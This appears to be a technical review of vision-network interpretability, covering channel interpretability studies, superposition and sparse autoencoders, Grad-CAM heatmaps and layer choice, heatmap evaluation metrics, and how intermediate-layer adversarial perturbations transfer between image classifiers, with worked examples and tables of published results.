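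Other participants described features in words, and Colin and colleagues measured how well the descriptions matched the images and each other. Across the two tasks, 377 participants were tested on features from six vision transformers. Four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from large datasets, and two were ordinary classifiers. The median clicking score was 86 per cent for the larger classifier, compared with 71 to 80 per cent for the foundation models. People were most confident about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so a feature can seem clearer than it is.

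This study used only the final representation of each network, so it provides no evidence about depth. Its results match the 2023 finding that a more capable network doesn't necessarily have features that are easier to understand.

### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Some channels respond to several things with no obvious connection, such as the InceptionV1 channel that produced cats, foxes and cars. Some odd combinations are easier to explain. Zhou and colleagues found a GoogLeNet channel that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, which have a similar shape.

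One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels. For example, in a layer with two channels, a dog might produce activations of (1, 0) at a given position, a wheel (0, 1) and stripes (0.6, 0.8). The first channel responds to both dogs and stripes, but the two channels together distinguish all three features. This works as long as the features rarely occur at the same position, because a dog feature of 0.6 combined with a wheel feature of 0.8 would produce (0.6, 0.8), the same as stripes.

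In general, the activations h at one position are a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = Σ_k v_k w_k

Here w_k is the direction for feature k, such as (0.6, 0.8) for stripes, and v_k is how strongly the feature is present. If there are more features than channels, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so some features must interfere with each other.

If features were equally likely to lie in any direction, single channels would be no more meaningful than random mixtures of channels. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5. A rotation mixes the channels but loses no information. For example, a 45-degree rotation of two channels replaces activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The rotated channels matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the originals. Yet when Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy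 was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

So training tends to align features with individual channels, at least in this network, even though the classifier doesn't need that alignment. The result doesn't show that every channel has a single meaning or that no better set of directions exists.

If superposition makes channels hard to interpret, a layer with more channels should have clearer ones, unless it also learns more features. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of channels in conv5, from 256 to 768. The wider network matched many more distinct concepts, but increasing the number of channels to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Zimmermann and colleagues had hoped that larger networks would need less superposition and be easier to interpret, but their results didn't support this. Larger networks may learn more features,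 so neither result shows whether superposition is the main cause of mixed responses.

### Do sparse autoencoders give clearer features?

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions. In its basic form, it learns a large set of directions w_k and represents each list of activations with strengths z_k that minimise

‖h − Σ_k z_k w_k‖² + λ Σ_k z_k, with every z_k ≥ 0

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second, weighted by λ, favours explanations that use few directions. For the activations (0.6, 0.8), one stripe direction with strength 1 incurs a penalty of λ, while a dog at 0.6 and a wheel at 0.8 together incur 1.4λ. The autoencoder would therefore represent the activations as stripes. If dogs and wheels seldom appear together, this would be correct for most photographs but wrong for those that contain both.

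Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find extra curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1. This is good evidence that the method works in early layers, because researchers can test such features on drawn curves.

The evidence for deep layers is less direct. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons. Some of its deep channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures inside a cell. A sparse autoencoder replaced the layer's 512 channels with up to 4,096 directions, and its maps highlighted individual structures, such as the envelope around the nucleus.

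These clearer maps left out much of the layer's activity, so a person who studied only them would miss much of what the layer represents. With the strong penalty that Park and colleagues used for interpretation, only 2.9 directions were active on average, and the reconstruction missed 72 per cent of the variance in the activations. With a weaker penalty, 13.2 directions were active and the reconstruction missed 24 per cent. Even with the strong penalty, a linear classifier was 88.2 per cent accurate, compared with 90.3 per cent on the original channels, so the directions kept most of the information it needed.

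Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for all six transformers in 2026, so their results compare networks and don't show whether people find learned directions easier to understand than channels. They also summarise an earlier study of convolutional networks by Colin and others, which found that testing individual channels can hide differences between networks because superposition affects some networks more than others. This suggests comparisons between layers could have the same problem. If deep layers have more superposition, their individual channels might seem confusing even when the underlying features are clear.

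The way researchers display a direction also affects how clear it seems. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated images that different methods had synthesised for the same 100 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which method had made each image. All the raters gave EnergyDPS higher scores than MACO and another method.

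### Knowing what a feature does in the network

People may accurately predict what activates a channel without understanding its role. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a channel that detects feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly would mostly show birds, so a participant could choose the right image by looking for beaks or blue sky. To find out whether the channel detects feathers, researchers have to separate them from the rest of the bird or trace the weights that lead to the channel.

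Researchers have explained how some channels in InceptionV1's first five layers are computed from their inputs, including the curve detectors and the black-and-white detector in mixed3a. Deeper features are probably harder to explain this way. The inputs to a mixed3b channel are mixed3a channels, which have inputs of their own, so a full explanation needs more steps with each layer. Many channels in mixed3b, the last of those five layers, already fit no simple description. This evidence comes from attempts to explain particular channels, and there is no comparable score for every layer.

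Borowski and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Morcos and others which suggested that units with easily understood features are less important to a network. Even if a deep channel has a clear label, such as "dog", the network may therefore rely more on other channels to recognise a dog.

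## Which layer should a heatmap be computed from?

A heatmap marks the parts of a photograph credited with a network's output, such as the score for "tiger cat". It is meant to show which parts led the network to its answer, which can't be learned just from knowing what a channel responds to. Many methods build heatmaps from the feature maps of a single layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method.

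### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2016) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each of the last layer's channels with its average over all positions. The network then computes each category's score y as a weighted sum of these averages:

y = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_p A_k(p)

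A_k(p) is channel k's activation at position p, Z is the number of positions, and w_k is the category's weight for that channel. Swapping the two sums gives

y = (1/Z) Σ_p [Σ_k w_k A_k(p)]

The expression in brackets has one value per position. These values average to the score, so they form a heatmap, which CAM enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph assumes that each position in the map corresponds to the same position in the photograph, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls "a huge leap of trust". A deep unit's receptive field can be as wide as the image, so the assumption is reasonable mainly because pixels near the centre of the field usually have the most influence on the unit.

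CAM doesn't work on AlexNet or VGG, which have fully connected layers after the convolutions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weight w_k with an average gradient, which exists for any layer:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_k(p)

L(p) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(p))

The table applies this to a layer with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The gradients average 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so the weighted sum at each position is 2A₁ − A₂.

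| Position | A₁ | Gradient, channel 1 | A₂ | Gradient, channel 2 | 2A₁ − A₂ | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 7 | 7 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM then interpolates the four values up to the size of the image, which produces a smooth blob on the left side.

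The ReLU removes negative values, which often mark other objects. Selvaraju and colleagues measured its effect by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region in ImageNet photographs. They counted an error if the category or the box was wrong. The error rate was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it.

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is w_k/Z at every position of the last layer. Grad-CAM then gives the same heatmap as CAM, except that the overall scale differs and negative values are set to zero.

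### Fine maps and coarse maps

For a 224 × 224 image, a 7 × 7 map, typical of a ResNet's last stage, has one value for each 32 × 32 block of pixels. A 14 × 14 map, such as the one from VGG-16's last convolution, has one for each 16 × 16 block, and an early layer's 56 × 56 map has one for each 4 × 4 block. Enlarging a map makes it smoother but adds no detail, so a 7 × 7 map can't show whether a network relied on a bird's beak or its eye if both fall in the same block. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM failed to highlight bicycles in one photograph, perhaps because the 14 × 14 map was too coarse for such thin objects.

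Early maps have the necessary detail, but their channels are not very specific to any one category. An edge channel is active on a cat, a dog and a sofa, so the heatmap can separate them only through the channel weights. When Selvaraju and colleagues made "tiger cat" heatmaps from successively earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the highlighted regions matched the cat less and less well.

### Why averaging fails in early layers

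Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, but in an early layer the same feature can raise a category's score in one place and lower it in another. Suppose an edge channel has an activation of 5 on a cat's ear and 5 on a fence, with gradients of +1 and −1 for the "cat" score. The gradients average to zero, so the channel adds nothing to the heatmap. If they were +3 and −1, the average would be 1, and the channel would add as much to the heatmap at the fence as at the ear.

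Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that averaging each channel's gradient over positions loses nothing at the layer just before global average pooling, because the gradient is the same at every position. In networks without global average pooling, averaging can cause errors even at the last convolutional layer.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, exposed such errors with grids of four photographs, two of them from the same category. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each one its own classifier, so the other three could not affect its score. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs from the shared category, although only one could have influenced the score. The gradient was zero throughout the other, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid to get one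 weight per channel, then applies that weight everywhere in the grid.

LayerCAM (2021) avoids this by using a separate weight at each position:

L(p) = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(∂y/∂A_k(p)) · A_k(p))

In the example with gradients of +1 and −1, LayerCAM assigns 5 to the ear and 0 to the fence. In Rao and colleagues' test, it assigned importance only to the photograph that could affect the score.

LayerCAM discards evidence against the category. If one channel contributes +5 at a position and another contributes −4, LayerCAM gives 5. HiResCAM multiplies gradients by activations and keeps the negative products in the sum, so it gives 1. Cai argues that LayerCAM and some related methods often confuse locating an object with explaining a decision. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, a good heatmap for the orchid category "yellow lady's slipper" shouldn't focus on either animal.

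### How scores change with depth

*Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) gives the clearest numbers. It compares four methods on a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The score is pixel average precision, which measures how well a heatmap ranks the bird's pixels above the background. A perfect ranking scores 100. PCS is designed for intermediate layers, and BagCAMs, the paper's own method, combines many classifiers, each derived from a different position in the feature map.

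| Method | Stage 1 (56 × 56) | Stage 2 (28 × 28) | Stage 3 (28 × 28) | Stage 4 (28 × 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.05 | 19.61 | 68.69 | 65.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 13.16 | 32.01 | 76.33 | 71.49 |
| PCS | 42.01 | 51.36 | 72.96 | 65.94 |
| BagCAMs | 71.35 | 78.71 | 84.38 | 72.98 |

Grad-CAM's score rises from 19.61 at stage 2 to 68.69 at stage 3. Resolution can't explain the rise, because this modified ResNet keeps the same grid size from stage 2 onwards. BagCAMs scores 71.35 even at stage 1, which suggests that the early maps contain useful information about the bird's location and that Grad-CAM's weighting loses it. At stage 4, Grad-CAM and the original CAM have the same score, as the derivation predicts.

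Every method does best at stage 3, so the last layer is not always the best choice for finding an object. But heatmaps score higher if they cover the whole bird. If the network identifies a species by its head, a heatmap that marks only the head may be a better explanation but score lower.

Rao and colleagues compared methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet-18. They again used grids of four ImageNet photographs, but this time the network processed the whole grid at once. The score was the share of positive credit that fell on the photograph of the chosen category, so a uniform heatmap would score 0.25. Grad-CAM and the other methods that weight activation maps, except LayerCAM, improved with depth. Their median scores at the input were below 0.25. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023)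 found the same pattern in VGG19 and ResNet-152.

Grad-CAM's reputation seems to come partly from the layer where people usually apply it. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one, is normally applied to pixels and gives noisy heatmaps. When Rao and colleagues applied it at the final layer, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did.

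After a very wide blur, pixel-level heatmaps from integrated gradients on VGG11 scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The advantage of deep heatmaps in such tests may therefore come partly from their smoothness. However, blurring removes the fine detail that is the main reason to use an early layer.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Location scores measure how well a heatmap matches the object's location, but the network's output may depend on something else, such as the background. Deletion and insertion tests instead measure how removing or adding the highlighted pixels changes the output.

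A deletion test removes pixels from the heatmap's highest-ranked to its lowest and tracks the predicted category's probability. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and is 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after each successive quarter of the pixels is removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25. A poor heatmap might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of 0.625. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

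Both tests have to replace the missing pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested heatmaps for classifiers that identify defects on silicon wafers, using a score where lower is better. When they replaced the deleted pixels with zeros, a vision transformer's attention-based heatmaps scored 0.221 and a ResNet-18's Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 0.486. When they used blurred pixels instead, the ResNet-18's heatmaps did better, scoring 0.559 against the transformer's 0.693. They suggest that blurring a small region can leave enough of the defect visible for the classifier to recognise it.

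This could also bias comparisons between layers. Pixels selected with a fine map from an early layer may be scattered, so that after they are removed their neighbours still show the pattern, while a coarse map from a deep layer leads to whole blocks being removed.

The wafer study also shows how badly the usual choice of layer can work. The ResNet-18's Grad-CAM heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, and their average rank correlation with the defects was only 0.037. Low resolution probably contributed, because a standard ResNet-18 reduces images 64 pixels wide, like these, to a 2 × 2 grid by its last stage. Jia and colleagues did not test earlier layers. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and does not require choosing a layer, had a deletion score of 0.091 on the same network. It also replaces pixels with zeros, which may have helped it in this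 test.

Resolution affects simpler tests too. In the pointing game, a heatmap succeeds if its highest point falls on the object. Under one common rule, if several pixels tie for the maximum, only one of them has to fall on the object. A heatmap made of large uniform blocks has many tied pixels, so it is more likely to succeed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) averages every heatmap over the same 16 × 16-pixel cells before scoring, which narrows the gap between the leading methods. The same correction would make comparisons between layers fairer.

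### A critique of the scores

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) shows that some popular scores reward useless heatmaps. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and measures how much the category's probability falls. A heatmap with a value of 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

ADCC is meant to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the heatmap's average value, which should be low. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a new one made from the masked photograph. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three measures, converted so that higher is better.

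Domeniconi and colleagues tested a heatmap that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which only dims the photograph. If dimming doesn't lower the probability or change the heatmap, ADCC is 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75. In their experiments, this heatmap scored about as well as real ones.

Their alternative, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD, a variant of the deletion test. ROAD compares the effect of removing the most important pixels with that of removing the least important, and replaces the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. To check ARCC, the team placed geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the category, so a good heatmap should mark only the shape. ARCC agreed best with this standard. On a second synthetic dataset, of birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop did worst on both datasets.

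ROAD, like deletion and insertion, depends only on how the pixels rank by heatmap value. Taking the eighth root of every value in one heatmap made it much more diffuse but left its ROAD score at 0.71, whereas its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

### Guiding early maps with deep ones

The same team's RefineCAM tries to combine the detail of early maps with the category information in deep ones. It makes a heatmap at a chosen layer and at selected deeper layers, enlarges them all to image size, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

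L_refined(p) = L₁(p) · L₂(p) · … · L_N(p)

If an early map has 0.9 on a cat's ear and 0.8 on a fence, and a deep map has 0.9 and 0.1, RefineCAM multiplies them to get 0.81 for the ear and 0.08 for the fence. The fence nearly disappears, and the ear keeps its fine outline. But if any map has a zero at the ear, RefineCAM can't recover the ear.

The table gives average ARCC scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for heatmaps from the earliest stage tested, before and after refinement. Score-CAM weights each channel by the network's response to a photograph masked with that channel's map. Cai's ShapleyCAM uses both first and second derivatives. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by the picture from guided backpropagation, whose output barely changed in the weight-randomisation checks.

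| Method | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

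Refinement helped the first four methods on all three convolutional networks. LayerCAM gained little, perhaps because its position-by-position weights had already removed some of the noise. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on every network, and most methods got worse on the transformer.

Some of the gain may come from how ARCC works. Squaring a heatmap with values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The values keep the same order, so ROAD doesn't change, but their average falls from 0.5 to 0.375, which improves the complexity score. Multiplying several similar maps has much the same effect, even if the deep maps add no information. The comparison also leaves out ordinary heatmaps from the last layer, so it doesn't show whether a refined early map is better than the one most people use.

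### What to report with a heatmap

Anyone who publishes a heatmap should name the layer and give the map's size before enlargement. From "Grad-CAM, ResNet-50, last stage, 7 × 7", a reader can work out that each value covers a 32 × 32 block of a 224-pixel image. That resolution may be enough to support a claim that the network used the bird rather than the branch, but not a claim that it used the beak. Anyone who reports a deletion or insertion score with the heatmap should also state what replaced the missing pixels.

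The user should then repeat the heatmap at adjacent layers, including at least one with a different resolution, and say whether the conclusion still holds. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues saw that heatmaps changed only slightly between most neighbouring layers but changed more where the dimensions of the feature maps changed, so agreement between two layers of the same size is weak evidence. If the 7 × 7 map highlights a bird's head and the 14 × 14 map highlights its feet, the user should show both and not claim that the network relied on either part.

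## How does the choice of layer affect an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation can be too faint to notice in a photograph and still change the category a network assigns to the image. The small change becomes a large one somewhere between the pixels and the category scores. A perturbation designed to disturb a middle layer often fools other networks better than one designed to change the scores directly.

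### A small change in one filter

Suppose each of the 363 weights in an AlexNet conv1 filter is either 0.01 or −0.01, and every colour value beneath the filter goes up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the products add up and the filter's output rises by 363 × 0.01 × 8, or about 29. If the signs are random, the changes are just as large but most of the products cancel, so the output typically shifts by √363 × 0.01 × 8, or about 1.5.

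The aligned shift grows with the number of weights, while the random shift grows with the square root of that number. A conv2 filter that spans 96 channels has 2,400 weights, so aligned changes in its input would have 49 times the effect of random ones, compared with 19 times in conv1.

An aligned perturbation is a faint copy of the filter, so it has the largest relative effect where the photograph contains little of the filter's pattern. If a patch matches the filter perfectly, with values 50 levels above and below the average, the output is about 180, and the perturbation adds 29, an increase of 16 per cent. On a plain patch, where the output is near zero, the same perturbation accounts for almost all of the activation.

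Nobody can align the pixels with every filter at once, because 96 filters cover each patch and neighbouring patches overlap. The fast gradient sign method finds a compromise by following the gradient of the classification loss J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

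### How much could each layer amplify a change?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial perturbations for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels. To see where such a change could grow, they calculated a limit L for each layer, such that

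‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

Here φ is the layer, x is its input and r is a change to that input. The bars denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a convolutional or fully connected layer, L is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. The ReLU can't increase the distance between two inputs, so it doesn't raise the limit. Multiplying the limits of successive layers gives a limit for the network up to the last of those layers.

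| Layer | Limit for the layer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| conv2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| conv3 | 7 | 190 |
| conv4 | 7.5 | 1,400 |
| conv5 | 11 | 16,000 |
| fc6 | 3.12 | 50,000 |
| fc7 | 4 | 200,000 |
| fc8 | 4 | 790,000 |

The products leave out AlexNet's normalisation steps and are calculated as if pooling cannot lengthen a change. That is true only when pooling windows don't overlap. In AlexNet they overlap, so one position can be the maximum of up to four windows, and each pooling step could double the length of a change.

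Even so, the final figure is almost certainly far too high, because the product of the limits is only accurate if each layer most stretches the same change that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and leaves its second unchanged, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but together they multiply every input by 10. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large limit doesn't prove that adversarial perturbations exist, though a small one would rule them out. They suggest penalising large limits during training.

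Individual limits are also a poor guide to which layer is most fragile. In a network with ReLUs, multiplying a layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but it raises the earlier layer's limit tenfold and reduces the later layer's to a tenth.

### Measured growth

A relative measure avoids this problem of scale. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, divided the change in a layer's activations by the size of the original activations:

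E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

In this formula, f_l gives the activations of layer l, and the bars denote the sum of absolute values. If a photograph's activations add up to 200 and the perturbation changes them by a total of 50, E_l is 0.25.

They measured E_l through Inception v3 for 30 adversarial images and for images with random noise. They also tested a denoiser, a separate network meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The denoiser greatly reduced the difference in the pixels, but the remaining difference grew from layer to layer. By the top of the network, it was far larger than the effect of random noise and close to that of the original perturbation.

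The growth of E_l with depth depends on the pattern of the perturbation, since random noise passed through the same layers had a much smaller effect at the top. The comparison with noise is needed because deep feature maps are often mostly zero. Even a modest new activation can be large relative to the original ones, so E_l might rise with depth for any kind of change.

The leftover noise still affected classification. On images with perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, the denoiser cut the average pixel difference by more than 60 per cent, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4 to 13.8 per cent.

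An adversarial perturbation that is imperceptible in a photograph can be obvious in the network's feature maps, as in an example from Xie and colleagues that *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reproduces. The layer-by-layer measurements are more useful than this single example because they show how fast the noise grows.

### What a perturbation can aim for

Published attacks on image classifiers differ in what they are designed to change. In the table, F gives the activations at a chosen layer and δ is the perturbation, which can change each colour value by at most ε.

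| Aim | Objective | Needs a second photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the class score | Maximise the loss J(x + δ), or minimise it for a chosen wrong category | No |
| Push features away from their original values | Maximise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ | No |
| Imitate another image's features | Minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(g)‖ for a guide photograph g | Yes |

Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for wheels, and a photograph of a dog produces activations of (2, 0). The network classifies the photograph as a dog if fur exceeds wheels and as a car otherwise. An attack on the class score can use any change that makes wheels exceed fur. An attack that only maximizes distance from the original activations would favor (6, 0), at a distance of 4, over (0, 2), at a distance of about 2.8. But (6, 0) strengthens the dog classification. An attack that imitates the activations of a car photograph leads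 to (0, 2), which changes the classification to car.

Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 that one can perturb a photograph so that its internal activations become similar to those of a very different guide photograph, as described in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019). Engstrom and colleagues later did much the same with an ordinary ResNet-50. The objective in this kind of imitation resembles the one for model metamers, but the search starts from a photograph, and the perturbed image must stay close to it.

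The layer determines whether a faint perturbation can make one image's activations match another's. Conv1 activations contain enough detail to reconstruct a photograph closely, so a picture of a dog can't match the conv1 activations of a picture of a car without starting to look like a car. Deeper layers discard more of the image, so a faint change to the dog picture can produce the car picture's activations there.

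### The Intermediate Level Attack

An attacker without access to the target network can make a perturbation using another network, the source, and hope it transfers to the target. Perturbations made with I-FGSM often transfer poorly because they exploit weaknesses particular to the source network.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, suggested targeting the latest layer whose features are still shared with other networks. Early features such as edges are similar across networks, but changing them is only weakly connected to any category. The last layers are closely tied to categories, but they combine features in ways specific to one network. Yosinski and colleagues had found that deep features become specific to a task, and Huang, Gu and colleagues claim that they also become specific to the individual network.

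The Intermediate Level Attack starts from an existing adversarial image, such as one made with I-FGSM. Let d′ be the change that this image causes in the chosen layer's activations, and d″ the change caused by the new image. The 2019 version maximises

d″ · d′

In the dog example, suppose the first attack moves the activations from (2, 0) to (1, 1), so d′ is (−1, 1). Moving them on to (0, 2) gives d″ = (−2, 2) and a score of 4, while moving them to (6, 0) gives a score of −4. The attack therefore rewards large changes only if they are roughly in the direction the first attack found. The 2018 version rewards size and direction in separate terms, which requires an extra setting to balance them.

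The limit ε caps how much an adversarial perturbation can change the pixels. Within that limit, one perturbation can change a middle layer's activations much more than another of the same size if its pattern matches what the filters respond to.

Huang and colleagues tested the 2018 version on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 4 grey levels. Before the attack, all four networks were about 95 per cent accurate. The table shows their accuracy on adversarial images made with ResNet-18, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. Every attack had 20 steps in total.

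| Layer attacked in ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 (source) | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 44.5 |
| Normalisation after it | 12.6 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
| Stage 1 | 15.4 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Stage 2 | 12.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 |
| Stage 3 | 7.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 36.1 |
| Stage 4 | 5.5 | 42.4 | 43.2 | 57.0 |
| Category scores | 6.0 | 43.4 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
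| I-FGSM alone | 3.3 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 58.6 |

Stage 3 was the best layer to attack for all three targets. The perturbation from stage 3 was weaker than I-FGSM's on ResNet-18 itself but much stronger on the other networks. Attacking stage 4 instead removed nearly all of that advantage.

The gain was smaller against a stronger baseline attack. Adding momentum to I-FGSM, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, reduced SENet-18's accuracy to 33.8 per cent without attacking a middle layer. Attacking stage 3 reduced accuracy slightly further, to 30.1 per cent, while attacking stage 4 left it higher, at 40.1 per cent.

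Huang and colleagues used layer-disturbance curves to choose a layer without testing the attack on the target model. For every layer of the source model, these curves plot the ratio ‖d″‖/‖d′‖, where d″ is the change in activations caused by the new attack and d′ is the change caused by I-FGSM. The curve usually peaks at the layer under attack. They chose the latest layer that still produced a peak, which was stage 3 in ResNet-18.

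With I-FGSM as the starting attack, the layer chosen by this rule left the target networks' accuracy at most 1.4 percentage points higher than the best layer did. The rule performed well on four source networks, but it was found by examining those same networks.

The 2019 version also worked on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues used Inception v3 as the source and started from an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image. Adding the middle-layer objective reduced Inception v4's accuracy from 50.2 to 26.7 per cent.

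### Making a photograph resemble a category at one layer

The attacks in the table above are designed only to cause a mistake. Making the target network output a particular wrong category is harder, because the perturbation's evidence for that category then has to transfer from one network to another.

Imitating a single guide photograph had achieved this only rarely on ImageNet. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, therefore trained small classifiers to recognise a category from one layer's activations. Each one estimates p(c | F(x)), the probability that activations F(x) come from a photograph of category c. Their most successful targeted attack maximises

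p(c | F(x + δ)) + η · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

The first term makes the activations look typical of the chosen category, and the second pushes them away from their original values. The constant η was only one millionth, but adding the second term nearly doubled the success rate in some tests. One likely reason is that each step uses only the signs of the gradient. Once the probability is close to 1, its gradient almost disappears, so even a tiny second term can determine the step's direction.

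Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers for ten categories at successive depths of DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Perturbations transferred best to other networks from the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121, and from near the end of the third of four stages in ResNet-50. For a given source network, transfer rose and fell with depth in much the same way for each target network.

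They then repeated the attack at the best layers for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with changes of up to 16 grey levels. The table compares it with a momentum attack on the class scores.

| Source → target | Scores: any mistake (%) | Scores: chosen category (%) | Middle layer: any mistake (%) | Middle layer: chosen category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 81.2 | 29.0 |
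| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 81.7 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.3 | 2.9 | 82.6 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 46.7 | 1.3 | 78.9 | 15.9 |

The difference is largest in how often the attack produces the intended category. Attacking the scores caused mistakes in nearly half the photographs but almost never produced the intended category, so most of the transferred effect was not specific to that category.

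Inkawhich and colleagues also used the small classifiers to follow perturbations through the source and target networks, measuring at each layer how much they raised the estimated probability of the chosen category. Perturbations from early layers raised this probability mostly in early layers, and the effect faded with depth. Yet they caused many mistakes, which suggests that the change grew as it passed through the network without favouring the chosen category. Score attacks had their largest effect in the source network's last layers, but this didn't always carry over to the target's. Perturbations from the best layers raised the probability throughout both networks.

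### SAFER and the layers of Inception v3

Newer attacks give more weight to the features that matter most to the classifier. SAFER (Semantic and Abstract Features Disruption) comes from Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*. It multiplies each activation at the chosen layer by an importance weight w and searches for a perturbation that lowers the total:

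L(x + δ) = Σ w · F(x + δ)

The weights are gradients averaged over 30 altered copies of the photograph. To make each copy, SAFER replaces some blocks with blocks from photographs of other categories, then mixes the image's frequencies with a rotated version of them. The first alteration mainly affects recognisable content, and the second also affects edges and texture. Averaging should keep the features that matter in most copies and cancel those that matter only because of a detail in one copy.

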